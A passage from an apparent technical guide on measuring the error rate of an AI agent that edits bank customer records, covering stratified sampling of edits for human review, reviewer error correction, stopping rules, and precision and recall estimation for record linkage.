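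Leaving out people whose records can't be linked also creates bias. A US Census Bureau working paper, *Non-Random Assignment of Individual Identifiers and Selection into Linked Data* (2026), found that keeping only the survey respondents who could be linked tended to overstate average earnings. Giving more weight to linked people from groups with low linkage rates reduced the bias. This correction works only to the extent that the linked members of a group resemble the unlinked ones.

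Standard corrections for false links can also fail when the chance of a false link depends on the variables under study. *Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis* (2025) tested this case in simulations. Existing methods corrected one of three slopes but left the other two biased, and a method that assumed the same error rate for everybody did especially badly. A new method that modelled the dependence corrected all three slopes.

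### When past edits become the reference data

An agent's errors also affect how the bank judges its later work. Suppose a database has 1,000 pairs of records that belong together. The surnames agree in 950 of them and differ in 50, mostly because of marriage. The agent finds 940 of the pairs whose surnames agree but only five of those whose surnames differ.

At the end of the year, the bank uses the agent's 945 merges as known matches to update its weights. Surnames agree in 940 of them, so m, the estimated probability that two records of the same person share a surname, rises from 0.95 to 0.995. A different surname now divides the odds of a match by about 187, up from about 20. Next year the agent will miss even more matches for women who changed their surnames when they married, and the following update will make the surname weight more extreme still.

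If the bank also uses those 945 merges as its test set, it will measure recall of 100 percent. True recall is 94.5 percent overall and 10 percent for pairs with different surnames. The 55 missed pairs can't lower the score because they aren't in the test set, and any false merges in it count as correct.

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studies this process in general. In each round, a model trains on its earlier data plus new examples, some labelled by people and some by the previous model. The paper shows that accuracy can improve from round to round while bias grows. Its analysis assumes that the model's output doesn't change the examples it will see later. That assumption doesn't hold for a record-editing agent, because it changes the records themselves, and a wrongly merged cluster can lead to further errors.

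Human reviewers don't stop the feedback loop if they work from edited records. For example, the Okafor twins' golden record might list their two addresses as one man's address history. A reviewer would reasonably conclude that he had moved, and would approve the merge.

To break the loop, the bank should copy a random sample of original records before the agent starts and store it where the agent can't change it. People then label which records belong together, using evidence from outside the database, such as identity documents. The sample has to include possible matches that the software would reject, or it will miss the same married women the agent misses. It also needs enough people from small groups to measure each group's error rate separately. Even careful labels contain mistakes. In Barboi and colleagues' study, two reviewers disagreed on 3.9 percent of pairs, and a third person had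 to decide.

Nobody should use this sample to train the agent, write its instructions or set its thresholds, because the agent's score on it would then no longer show how it handles new records. Each new version of the agent should match the untouched originals from scratch, and the bank should compare the result with the human labels. The sample will also go out of date as customers marry and branches change how they enter data, so every few months the bank should set aside some new records before the agent edits them and have people label those too.

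## Sampling an agent's edits for human review

A bank that lets an agent edit live records needs to know how many of the edits are wrong. Checking them all would defeat the purpose of having an agent, so people check a random sample. If they check 300 of 10 million edits and find no errors, the agent could still have made about 100,000 wrong edits.

### What a clean sample rules out

If 1 percent of the edits were wrong, each randomly chosen edit would have a 99 percent chance of being correct. The chance of finding no errors in 300 checks would then be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A sample of 300 with no errors therefore rules out error rates above 1 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, but it doesn't rule out lower ones.

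For a clean sample of n edits, the highest error rate p that remains plausible solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean reviews | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong edits among 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |

Any errors in the sample raise the bound. One error in 300 reviews raises it to about 1.6 percent. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control software trained by trial and error, gives the number of test runs needed to show with 90 percent confidence that a system fails less than 5 percent of the time: 45 with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) applies the 3/n rule to AI agents and concludes that claiming less than 1 percent damage requires a few hundred clean runs for each set-up tested.

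The bound holds only if every edit had the same chance of selection. Checking 300 edits from one branch provides little information about the other branches. The bound also applies to edits, not damaged records. Since one bulk edit can damage many records, the bank should take bulk edits out of the pool and review them all.

### Dividing the edits into strata

Reviewers can learn more from the same number of checks if they sample likely and unlikely errors separately. Each group that they sample separately is a stratum. Suppose the bank sorts the 10 million edits by the agent's stated confidence:

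| Confidence | Edits | Error rate | Wrong edits | Standard deviation | Reviews, out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9,500,000 | 0.1% | 9,500 | 0.032 | 1,426 |
| Medium | 450,000 | 5% | 22,500 | 0.218 | 466 |
| Low | 50,000 | 30% | 15,000 | 0.458 | 109 |

The last column follows Neyman allocation, which gives each stratum a share of the reviews in proportion to its size times its standard deviation:

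n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N_k S_k.

Here n is the total number of reviews, N_h is the number of edits in stratum h, and S_h is the standard deviation of a single edit's result, counting an error as 1 and a good edit as 0. For an error rate p, S is √(p(1 − p)). It is largest at 50 percent and small where almost every edit is good. (The three rounded figures add up to 2,001.)

To estimate the total, the bank multiplies the share of errors in each sample by the size of the stratum. If reviewers find 1, 23 and 33 errors, the estimate is about 6,700 + 22,200 + 15,100, or 44,000 wrong edits. The true number is 47,000. The choice of allocation makes a large difference to how far such estimates typically miss:

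| How the bank spends 2,000 reviews | Standard error, in wrong edits |
|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 15,300 |
| In proportion to stratum size (1,900, 90 and 10) | 14,400 |
| Equally (about 667 each) | 12,300 |
| Neyman allocation | 9,400 |

A simple random sample would need about 5,300 reviews to match the 2,000 under Neyman allocation.

The high-confidence stratum gets 71 percent of the reviews, even though its edits are the least likely to be wrong, because it is so large that a small mistake about its error rate changes the estimated total of wrong edits by thousands. Even 1,426 reviews are barely enough. Reviewers have a 24 percent chance of finding no errors among them, which would make the estimate for that stratum zero. In that case, the bank should also report the 3/n upper bound, which would be about 20,000 wrong edits.

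Many companies instead send only the low-confidence edits to people. If the bank reviewed all 500,000 edits in the lower two strata, it would find 37,500 errors but miss the 9,500 in the top stratum, about a fifth of all the errors. It also wouldn't know how many it had missed, so to measure the error rate it has to sample the high-confidence edits too. Reviewing low-confidence edits is still the most efficient way to find errors to fix, since 100 reviews in the lowest stratum turn up about 30.

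### What an agent's confidence is good for

This kind of sampling is valid even when AI models are overconfident, as they often are. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, use a model's confidence only to sort its answers into strata, and reviewers then measure the accuracy of each stratum. The sorting has to separate better answers from worse ones, but answers the model is "95 percent sure" of don't have to be right 95 percent of the time.

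Choi and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions with known answers. In their test with images, all eight models were overconfident, one by nearly 60 percentage points. On 8,000 text questions, GPT-5.5 was right 80.5 percent of the time, and stratified samples estimated that figure with almost no bias. With 200 reviews, the typical error was 4.56 points when the reviews were divided equally among the strata, 2.46 when they were divided in proportion to stratum size, and 2.41 under Neyman allocation.

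A simple random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so splitting the reviews equally was worse than not stratifying. GPT-5.5's confidence scores were bunched together, and equal shares put too many reviews in small strata. Neyman allocation also improved very little on proportional shares, but it helps the bank much more because the bank's error rates range from 0.1 to 30 percent.

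An agent's log usually contains other information useful for sorting edits. Smith, Gammon and colleagues (2016), in *Sampling Procedures for Assessing Accuracy of Record Linkage*, studied 619,458 links between the 2011 Census of England and Wales and a follow-up survey, 0.22 percent of which were false. The best predictors of a false link were the step that produced it and how hard the area was to count. For a record-editing agent, the equivalents might be the type of edit, the size of the cluster and the number of filled-in fields.

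### Starting with a pilot

Neyman allocation requires knowing the error rates that the bank is trying to find. Thomson and Wray recommend getting rough values from a pilot of about 30 reviews per stratum in *Pilot Samples for Estimation of Linkage Error* (2026). In their comparison at the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), Neyman allocation based on pilots gave a margin of error of 0.85 percent, against 0.93 percent for proportional shares with the same number of reviews. Proportional shares would need about a fifth more reviews to reach 0.85 percent.

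If an agent makes very few errors, a pilot of 30 edits will probably contain none. In the bank's high-confidence stratum, this would happen 97 percent of the time. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the formula would assign no further reviews to 9.5 million edits.

Choi and colleagues avoid this by adding half an error and half a correct answer to each pilot. Suppose reviewers find zero, two and nine errors in the bank's three pilots. The adjusted error rate in the top stratum is 0.5/31, or 1.6 percent, which is far too high. The bank then splits the remaining 1,910 reviews into about 1,703, 174 and 33. This allocation isn't ideal, but its standard error is about 11,100, compared with 15,300 for a simple random sample.

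The bank shouldn't simply pool the pilot with the later reviews. When a stratum's pilot happens to find few errors, the stratum gets fewer later reviews, so the pilot's low error rate has more weight in the pooled average. Choi and colleagues treat the pilot's errors as a known count and use only the later sample to estimate errors in the rest of the stratum.

### Sampling by ambiguity

Lam and colleagues go beyond confidence scores in *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*. They tested their design on 50,000 records of historical people whose true identities were known. Splink's matching model scored 478,307 candidate pairs, and they sorted these into ten bands by match probability, from 1 (lowest) to 10 (highest).

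They then split each band by agreement pattern, meaning which fields agree fully, partly or not at all. Two pairs can have the same score when, for example, one has a changed surname and the other a different birth year, and one of these differences may be a much worse sign. They also split the pairs by gender to check whether the scores were equally reliable for men and women.

The new element is a measure of how ambiguous each record is. For every record, the model divides a probability of 1 among the possible matches and the option that none of them is right. "Matchability" is the part that goes to the possible matches. "Conditional perplexity" is the effective number of plausible candidates if there is a match:

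PP = exp(−Σ p_j log p_j),

where p_j is candidate j's share of the matchability. A single dominant candidate gives a value near 1, and four equally likely ones give exactly 4. Lam and colleagues grouped the records into six levels of ambiguity, and the most ambiguous group averaged about 77 plausible candidates per record. The more ambiguous a stratum, the more heavily they sampled it.

The sample size for each stratum depends on its number of pairs N, its expected match rate p and the margin of error w that the designers will tolerate:

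n = z²p(1 − p)N / (z²p(1 − p) + w²(N − 1)),

with z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With p = 0.5 and w = 0.05, a stratum of a million pairs needs 385 reviews, one of 1,000 needs 278, and one of 20 needs all 20. Splitting pairs four ways creates many small strata, and this makes the design expensive. With margins from 7 points in the lowest bands to 3 in the highest, it called for 109,479 reviews, or 22.9 percent of all pairs.

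Lam and colleagues then widened every margin by the same factor to save work. They aimed to review 5 percent of pairs, but rounding in the many strata brought the total to 34,263, or 7.2 percent. They compared both designs with the truth, assuming that reviewers never make mistakes:

| Band | Mean match probability | True match rate | Error with 23% reviewed (points) | Error with 7% reviewed (points) |
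|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.17% | 1.06 | 3.53 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 4.51% | 7.31 | 13.54 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 26.96% | 11.44 | 23.26 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 71.35% | 4.60 | 10.53 |
| 7 | 0.15 | 72.54% | 5.45 | 12.33 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 89.21% | 0.71 | 1.11 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 98.16% | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 99.99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All pairs | | 48% | 4.24 | 9.32 |

The smaller sample kept most of the larger one's accuracy in bands 8 to 10, where an agent would do most of its merging. In the middle bands, where matches and non-matches mix, the errors roughly doubled. The smaller sample also represented agreement patterns less well. In band 10, 60 percent of it would have had to change patterns to match the population, up from 41 percent with the larger sample. The gender mix drifted by a further 4 to 11 points, but the mix of ambiguity levels hardly changed.

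The overall errors are suspiciously large, however. A simple random sample of 34,263 pairs would usually estimate the overall match rate to within about half a point, but this design was off by 9.3 points. The error was also nearly the same in all five runs (at most 9.36), whereas errors from random sampling vary between runs. Weighting each stratum by its size should give the right answer on average, so the test probably left out some strata or weighted them wrongly. Until someone explains the gap, a bank that wants a single overall error rate is better off with a few large strata.

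The inaccurate match probabilities also made the calculated sample size too small. In band 6, the model gave pairs an average match probability of 2 percent, but 71 percent were matches. The sample-size formula used 5 percent, the lowest value Lam and colleagues allowed. For a stratum of 1,000 pairs and a 5-point margin of error, that gives 69 reviews when 240 are needed, a mistake that a pilot would have exposed.

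### The Canadian design and the ONS toolkit

Statistics Canada had already developed a simpler scheme. In *Mesurer la qualité d'un couplage probabiliste par des vérifications manuelles*, Dasylva, Abeysundera and colleagues (2016) form strata from match weights alone and use the model's match probabilities to calculate the Neyman allocation. At least three people independently judge each pair, or a subsample if money is short, and the majority decides. Reviewers must answer yes or no, because they might choose "don't know" too hastily if it were an option.

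The researchers tried the review method on links between 2.3 million health survey records and 3.6 million death records. They reviewed 1,000 pairs, weighted to represent the rest, and estimated precision at 98.64 percent. They split the reviews equally across eight strata instead of using Neyman allocation because a first reviewer had already worked through that sample. One stratum held 21,198 pairs, most of those the software had linked, but got only 125 reviews. Each false link found there therefore added about 170 to the estimated total of false links, which was only 474.

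The ONS is now trying to make this kind of work routine through its QUAIL project. *QUAIL* (Linaker, Maizey and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project packages methods for forming strata, drawing samples, reviewing pairs and calculating precision and recall with confidence intervals. Earlier in the project, *Developing a generalisable stratification approach for clerical review of linked data* (Maizey, Platcha and colleagues, 2024) set out to choose strata automatically from the distribution of scores instead of using fixed thresholds. Automatic strata would suit an agent whose scores change with each new model.

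### When the reviewers are wrong

So far, the reviewers have been perfect. Suppose instead that they catch 90 percent of wrong edits and wrongly flag 1 percent of good ones. If the true error rate is 0.5 percent, they will report

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 99.5% = 1.4%,

nearly three times the truth. More than two-thirds of their flags are false alarms, because there are 199 good edits for every bad one. The problem gets worse as agents improve. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when only 0.1 percent of items are bad, a false alarm rate of just 0.1 percent makes about half of all findings false.

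If the bank knows how often its reviewers make each kind of mistake, it can work backwards. Let r be the reported error rate, s the share of wrong edits that reviewers catch and f the share of good edits that they wrongly flag. The true rate is then

(r − f) / (s − f).

In the example, this is (1.445% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.5 percent. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen correction, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same one for AI graders.

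The correction is very sensitive to f, the share of good edits that reviewers flag. If the bank thinks f is 0.5 percent when it is really 1 percent, the corrected rate is 1.06 percent, twice the true rate. If it thinks f is 1.5 percent, the corrected rate is negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of the four corrected rates for one film catalogue were also negative, because the estimate of false alarms depended on only three examples.

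Real reviewers can also make one kind of mistake much more often than the other. In the Canadian test, Dasylva and colleagues estimated that individual reviewers rejected 2.97 percent of true matches and accepted 0.15 percent of non-matches. Reviewers with those error rates would flag about 3 percent of an agent's correct merges, so if 0.5 percent of its merges were wrong, they would report an error rate of about 3.5 percent. They would probably do better on easy pairs, but a bank that took the 3.5 percent literally might shut down a good agent.

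### Second opinions and seeded errors

Having more people judge each edit removes many of these false alarms. Suppose three reviewers each catch 90 percent of errors and flag 1 percent of good edits, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, they catch 97.2 percent of the errors and flag only 0.03 percent of the good edits. At a true error rate of 0.5 percent, they would report a rate of 0.52 percent. The third reviewer is needed only when the first two disagree, which happens with about 2 percent of edits, so 2,000 edits take roughly 4,040 reviews instead of 6,000.

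But reviewers often share the same mistakes. Three people who see only the two Okafor records could all approve the false merge, and their agreement would make it look safer. In *A Simple Sampling Method for Estimating the Accuracy*, Boyd, Guiver and colleagues had seven people review pairs from artificial data with known answers. The reviewers' agreement was 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is usually considered good. Their precision estimates were very similar, but all were slightly too low, especially at low match scores. The reviewers said true matches were hard to recognise at those scores because the records had so few fields. For the Okafors, one reviewer with access to identity documents would help more than two extra reviewers without it.

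The reviewers in that experiment could also see the match scores. Dasylva and colleagues advise against this, because a reviewer who sees a high score may defer to the software. For *Governance by Evidence* (2025), a person checked 1,000 items without seeing the AI's labels or reasons. Hiding an agent's decision is harder because a merged record shows what the agent did. The bank can retrieve the two original records and mix them with pairs that the agent left apart. For a corrected field, it can show the old and new values in random order, along with the source document.

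The bank can measure how accurate its reviewers are by adding edits with known answers to their queue. These seeded edits should exist only in the review software, so that nobody writes a deliberate error into a live record. They must also be as hard to judge as the agent's real edits. If reviewers catch 98 percent of obvious seeded errors but only 60 percent of the agent's real errors, the corrected estimate will be 0.3 percent when the true error rate is 0.5 percent.

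The bank needs more known good edits than known errors. With 1,000 known good edits, the estimate of a 1 percent false alarm rate has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, which is larger than the error rate the bank is trying to measure. Choi and colleagues point out that reviewing more of the agent's edits can't remove that uncertainty. When errors are rare, reducing false alarms makes more sense than correcting for them afterwards. One way to do this with little extra work is to send every flagged edit to a second reviewer, mixed with enough unflagged ones that the reviewer can't tell which is which.

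### After the model or the prompt changes

An error rate estimated from a sample applies only to the version of the agent that made those edits. If the vendor installs a new model or someone rewrites the instructions, last month's sample no longer shows how the agent behaves, even if the task is the same.

Detecting a change in the error rate by comparing two random samples takes many reviews. If the rate doubles from 0.5 to 1 percent, the bank needs to review about 4,700 edits from before the change and 4,700 from after it to have an 80 percent chance of noticing. A weekly check of 100 edits would go from finding about one error every two weeks to about one a week, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

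A paired test needs far less work. The bank runs the old and new versions on the same 50,000 records in a copy of the database, and reviewers check only the edits where the two differ. If 600 edits differ, reviewers can count the errors the change added and removed by checking just those 600. *ANI-Gamut* similarly replays identical faults in different set-ups and compares the cases where damage occurred in only one set-up. A paired test misses errors that both versions make, so the bank still needs a random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

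*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep adjusting the amount of review as the agent changes. People check every decision below a confidence threshold and a random share γ of those above it. An error found above the threshold raises it, which sends more decisions to people. An error below the threshold lets it drift down. Since people see only a fraction of the confident decisions, each error they find there counts for more, such as 20 errors if γ is 5 percent.

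The bank chooses α, the share of all errors that may escape review. Gibbs and colleagues proved that the actual share differs from α by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / number of errors,

where η controls how far the threshold moves each time. This holds even if the confidence scores are useless or the agent's behaviour changes. With η = 0.01 and γ = 5 percent, the numerator is 120. After 47,000 errors, the share is within about a quarter of a percentage point of the target. After 47 errors, the formula guarantees nothing.

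The method can also require an enormous amount of review. In the bank's case, reviewing all 500,000 medium- and low-confidence edits would still miss 20 percent of the errors. To miss only 10 percent, people would also have to check about half of the 9.5 million high-confidence edits. Gibbs and colleagues therefore offer a second target for rare errors, which limits unreviewed errors as a share of all decisions. A limit of 0.1 percent would allow 10,000 errors among 10 million edits, so the bank could leave all the high-confidence edits unreviewed, since they contain 9,500 errors. Both guarantees assume that reviewers are always right.

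### Deciding when to stop

The 3/n bound is valid only if the bank decides on n in advance. Suppose a team needs 300 clean reviews in a row to approve an agent, and starts again from zero whenever it finds an error, perhaps after a small fix to the prompt. If the fixes leave the true error rate at 1 percent, the team will still get 300 clean reviews in a row after about 1,900 reviews on average. Those 300 look like good evidence only because the team ignored the errors it found earlier.

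If the bank wants an estimate of a certain precision but doesn't know the error rate, it can review edits in random order until it has found a fixed number of errors. Smith and colleagues show that the number needed is about (1 − p)/c² + 2, where p is the error rate and c is the standard error as a share of p. When errors are rare, p hardly affects the result, so the bank doesn't need to know it. For c = 20 percent, the bank needs to find 27 errors.

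At the bank's overall error rate of 0.47 percent, finding 27 errors would take about 5,700 reviews. Neyman allocation reaches the same precision with 2,000 reviews if the bank knows the error rate in each stratum. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend Neyman allocation when reasonable estimates of those rates exist, and this stopping rule otherwise.

Another approach is to calculate a bound that stays valid however often the bank checks it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) does this for the chance that an AI system will fail in a way testers haven't yet seen. The method updates an upper bound on that chance after each test. With high probability, the bound never falls below the true value during testing, so testers can stop as soon as it drops below their threshold. This is useful before launch, but the bound doesn't cover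 failures testers have already seen, so the agent could pass and still make a known mistake often.

A similar problem arises when the bank uses its reviews to choose the confidence level above which the agent may act alone. If it tries 20 thresholds on one small sample, one may look safe by luck. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) tests all candidate rules together, limiting the chance of picking a bad one. It then picks the passing rule that should let the AI handle the most cases without help.

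### Why complaints can't replace a sample

Complaints cost the bank nothing to collect, and a month without any may look like evidence that the agent is working well. But the number of complaints depends on how many errors people notice and bother to report, as well as on how many the agent makes. Suppose one false split in 20 leads to a complaint, but only one false merge in 200, because duplicates are easier to see:

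| | False splits | False merges | All errors | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 55 |
| New model | 200 | 5,000 | 5,200 | 35 |

Complaints fall by more than a third while errors more than double. The bank could correct for this if it knew what share of each kind of error people report, but it needs a random sample to learn that. If nobody complains, the bank has no count to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) similarly argues that when an automated checker misses most errors, a count near zero is almost no guide to the true error rate.

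Complaints also arrive late, and they come mostly from people who read their statements and have time to call. They are still useful for finding kinds of error nobody had thought of, which the bank can then add to its seeded edits. A sudden rise in complaints just after a new model goes live is a good reason to draw a fresh sample that day. The bank should still draw its next planned sample if complaints fall.

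## Finding missed matches and measuring errors in whole clusters

A random sample of the bank's edits can show how many merges were wrong, but not how many merges the agent should have made and didn't. The agent's log may list pairs it considered and kept apart, but it won't include pairs it never compared.

Checking random pairs of records won't find these false splits either. A database of 1 million records contains about 500 billion pairs. Suppose 100,000 customers have two records each, and the agent has merged 90,000 of these pairs. The 10,000 it missed make up about one in every 50 million pairs in the database. A reviewer who checked one random pair a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 400 years, on average, to find one.

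### Sampling rejected pairs

Pairs that the software compared and rejected are a better place to look for missed matches. In the census data that Smith and colleagues studied, the software rejected just over 4 million pairs at its last step. Of these, 16,000 were true matches, so a reviewer who checked 1,000 at random would find about four. The reviewer would find more by concentrating on people over 64 and on pairs with a missing age or sex, where the software missed matches most often.

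These figures imply a recall of about 97.5 percent (618,000 correct links out of 634,000 true matches), but the count omits some missed matches. The software compared only records with the same postcode, so a match between two postcodes was never among the rejected pairs. To save work, Smith and colleagues also leave out the least likely pairs, such as a man's record and a woman's, so the sample excludes matches missed because a clerk entered the wrong sex.

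Organisations rarely report how many matches they lose to blocking, before records are compared. Dasylva and Goussanou (2021), in *Estimating the false negatives due to blocking in record linkage*, cite one exception, in which blocking lost 169 of an estimated 3,219 matching pairs (5.25 percent) in a list of 176,000 businesses.

### Counting pairs or counting customers

Recall also depends on the unit counted. Lauren and colleagues point out that 100 records in one cluster form 4,950 pairs, while 100 records in 50 clusters of two form only 50. Suppose a database contains 100 records for one company and two records for each of 50 people. Agent A groups the company's records correctly but leaves each person's two records separate. Agent B groups every person's records correctly but splits the company's records into two clusters of 50.

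| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise recall | 99% | 50% |
| Reference-record recall | 66% | 66% |
| B-cubed recall | 51% | 99% |
| Cluster recall | 2% | 98% |

Pairwise recall is the share of true pairs that the agent matched. Agent A scores 99 percent (4,950 of 5,000) even though it got 50 of the 51 customers wrong. Cluster recall is the share of true clusters that the agent reproduced exactly, so it reverses the ranking.

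The other two measures give partial credit. For reference-record recall, which Lauren and colleagues use, the evaluator picks one record from each true cluster and counts how many of the cluster's other records the agent put with it. A misplaced record therefore counts about the same in a large cluster as in a small one. For B-cubed recall, the evaluator calculates, for each record, the share of its true cluster that the agent put with it, including the record itself. In the version used here, the evaluator averages those shares within each cluster and then weights all clusters equally.

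Precision has the same problem. One false merge of two 50-record clusters lowers pairwise precision as much as 2,500 false merges that each join two single records, which would affect 5,000 customers. Barnes (2015), in *A Practioner's Guide to Evaluating Entity Resolution Results*, warns that pairwise scores can look too good when users care about the final entities.

A bank that wants to know how many customers have a wrong record should use a cluster measure. If it is adding up its exposure to large companies, pairwise recall may be more informative, partly because cluster recall counts a 100-record cluster with one record missing as a complete failure. Reporting both measures makes it much harder to overlook either errors spread across many customers or errors in the records of large companies.

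### Starting from one person's records

Reviewers can draw a record at random and look for every other record of the same person, which avoids searching through 500 billion pairs. Binette, York and colleagues (2023) developed this approach in *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* for PatentsView, a public database of US patents. Patents don't give each inventor a unique number, so PatentsView's software infers which patents name the same inventor.

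Finding all of one person's records tells reviewers whether a huge number of pairs match. In *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems*, Binette, Baek and colleagues (2024) give the example of a person with ten records in a database of about a million. Once reviewers have found all ten, they know 45 pairs that match and about 10 million that don't.

A person with ten records is ten times as likely to enter the sample as a person with one, so each sampled person gets a weight w of one divided by their number of records. For each person, reviewers then count three things:

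- M, the number of pairs among the person's own records
- T, the number of those pairs that the software put together
- O, the number of wrong links from the person's records to other people's

The estimates, in simplified form, are

precision = Σ wT / Σ w(T + O/2)

recall = Σ wT / Σ wM.

Each wrong link counts as half because it involves two people, and reviewers could have sampled either one. The published formulas also include a small correction because a ratio of two sample averages is slightly biased.

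Here is the calculation for three bank customers. The agent handled the first correctly, left out one of the second's records, and merged the third with a stranger who has two records:

| Customer | Records | w | M | T | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 4 | 1/4 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Third | 3 | 1/3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The weighted sum of T is 0.5 + 0.75 + 1, or 2.25, and the weighted sum of M is 3, so estimated recall is 2.25/3, or 75 percent. The six wrong links add 1/3 × 6/2, or 1, to the denominator for precision, which gives 2.25/3.25, or 69 percent. Three customers are far too few for a real estimate, but the calculation is the same for 400.

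### The inflated benchmark

Many evaluations instead calculate precision using only the links between labelled records. In the table above, the nine labelled records have seven links among them, all correct. The agent scores 100 percent even though it merged one of the three customers with a stranger, because the stranger's records aren't in the sample.

This will happen with almost any small sample. If the bank draws 100 of its 100,000 customers, any other given customer has about a one in 1,000 chance of being in the sample too. Nearly all the false merges therefore drop out of the test, while the correct ones stay.

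Binette and colleagues showed that scoring a matching rule only on a sample of records can overstate its precision. They used 10,000 artificial records and a deliberately poor rule whose true precision was 52 percent. In each of 5,000 trials, they drew 200 records, recovered the true clusters and scored the rule on those records alone. The score was usually close to 100 percent and never fell below 80 percent. The weighted estimate used the same labels and was right on average.

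They also ran a simulation on PatentsView's data. They treated its existing clusters as the truth, moved some records to wrong clusters, and tried to estimate the resulting precision from 100, 200 or 400 sampled records and their clusters. These are the typical errors, in percentage points:

| Records moved | 100 sampled | 200 sampled | 400 sampled | Naive score, any sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
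| 5% | 4.5 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 19.5 |
| 20% | 6.3 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 36.6 |

(The paper's text gives the highest rate as 25 percent, but its results tables give 20.) A larger sample improved the weighted estimate but not the naive one, which stayed near 100 percent regardless of the true value. Recall was much easier to estimate. With 400 sampled records, the typical error was at most half a percentage point, and even the naive calculation worked well, because every pair that recall depends on lies inside a labelled cluster.

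An inflated precision score can make a bank choose the wrong agent. Suppose a cautious agent has 98 percent precision and 85 percent recall, while a reckless one has 60 percent precision and 95 percent recall. The cautious agent has the higher F1, 0.91 against 0.74. But on a labelled sample where both appear to have perfect precision, the reckless agent has the higher F1, 0.97 against 0.92.

The same mistake can affect tests of how an agent treats a particular group. If an auditor keeps only the records of customers with Nigerian surnames and then computes precision, any wrong link to a customer outside the group is left out of the calculation. Binette and colleagues advise choosing the people first and then counting every link from their records, including links to records outside the group. Using this method, they found a gap of about 5 points in F1 between inventors whose names suggested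 Asian or Pacific Islander origins and other inventors, though with considerable uncertainty.

### What the PatentsView reviewers found

For the first study, two staff members independently resolved the same 100 inventors. They started with the software's cluster for each inventor, removed patents that belonged to someone else, and searched the database for patents that the software had missed. Binette and colleagues also applied their formulas to two older sets of labelled inventors:

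| Labelled data | Precision (standard error) | Recall (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| First staff member | 88% (3.4) | 95% (1.1) |
| Second staff member | 87% (3.6) | 96% (1.0) |
| Israeli inventors | 79% (not available) | 94% (not available) |
| 95 US inventors | 91% (2.7) | 91% (5.0) |

The naive calculation had put precision near 100 percent on all the labelled datasets. The 2024 study, which extended the sample to 400 inventors, again found that precision was generally lower than recall. This surprised the researchers because PatentsView had aimed for the opposite.

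The true figures may be somewhat worse, because the staff assumed a cluster was correct if they found no error in it. The recall estimate is probably the more optimistic of the two, since reviewers can see another inventor's patent in the cluster on their screen but will find a missing patent only if they search for the right name.

Small samples can also give false confidence. In another simulation by Binette and colleagues, true recall was 97 percent, but some samples of 200 contained no missed records. The formula then gave a recall of 100 percent with a margin of error of zero. Reasonably reliable margins required samples of 400 to 800. Even then, an error of 2 or 3 points in the precision estimate is too large for an agent that makes one false merge in 1,000. The bank should therefore use its sample of edits to measure false merges and use resolved customers to measure recall.

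The sampling method also affects which measures are reliable. Sampling records at random selects many large clusters, which suits pairwise measures but leaves few small clusters for estimating cluster precision and recall. Sampling clusters with equal probability selects few large ones, and in the PatentsView simulation it gave unreliable estimates of pairwise precision. Binette and colleagues suggest dividing records into strata by the size of the cluster the software put them in, so that the sample includes enough large and small clusters.

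Between samples, the bank can watch statistics that need no labels, such as the proportion of clusters that share a name with another cluster. At PatentsView, that proportion fell to nearly 5 percent, which would mean that almost 95 percent of inventors have a name nobody else uses. Several such statistics changed abruptly around 2021, when PatentsView changed its algorithm. A similar drop after an update to the bank's agent could mean that the agent has started merging customers who share a name.

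### Where to search for missed matches

To resolve a customer by hand or repair false splits, reviewers need to find records that the agent overlooked. The simplest way is to run several different searches for candidates, with looser criteria. Winkler (2005), in *Approximate String Comparator Search Strategies for Very Large Administrative Lists*, tested eleven searches on files from the 2000 US census with 606,411 known matches. The best single search, by postcode and first letter of the surname, found 90 percent of them. Another looked for people whose first and last names were swapped, as they were in about 5 percent of the matches.

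But each extra search usually finds fewer new matches. Winkler reports that by the fourth search, fewer than one candidate pair in a million may be a match. Loosening the rules too far can also harm the matcher, because Dasylva and Goussanou note that the matching weights become impossible to estimate when true matches are too rare.

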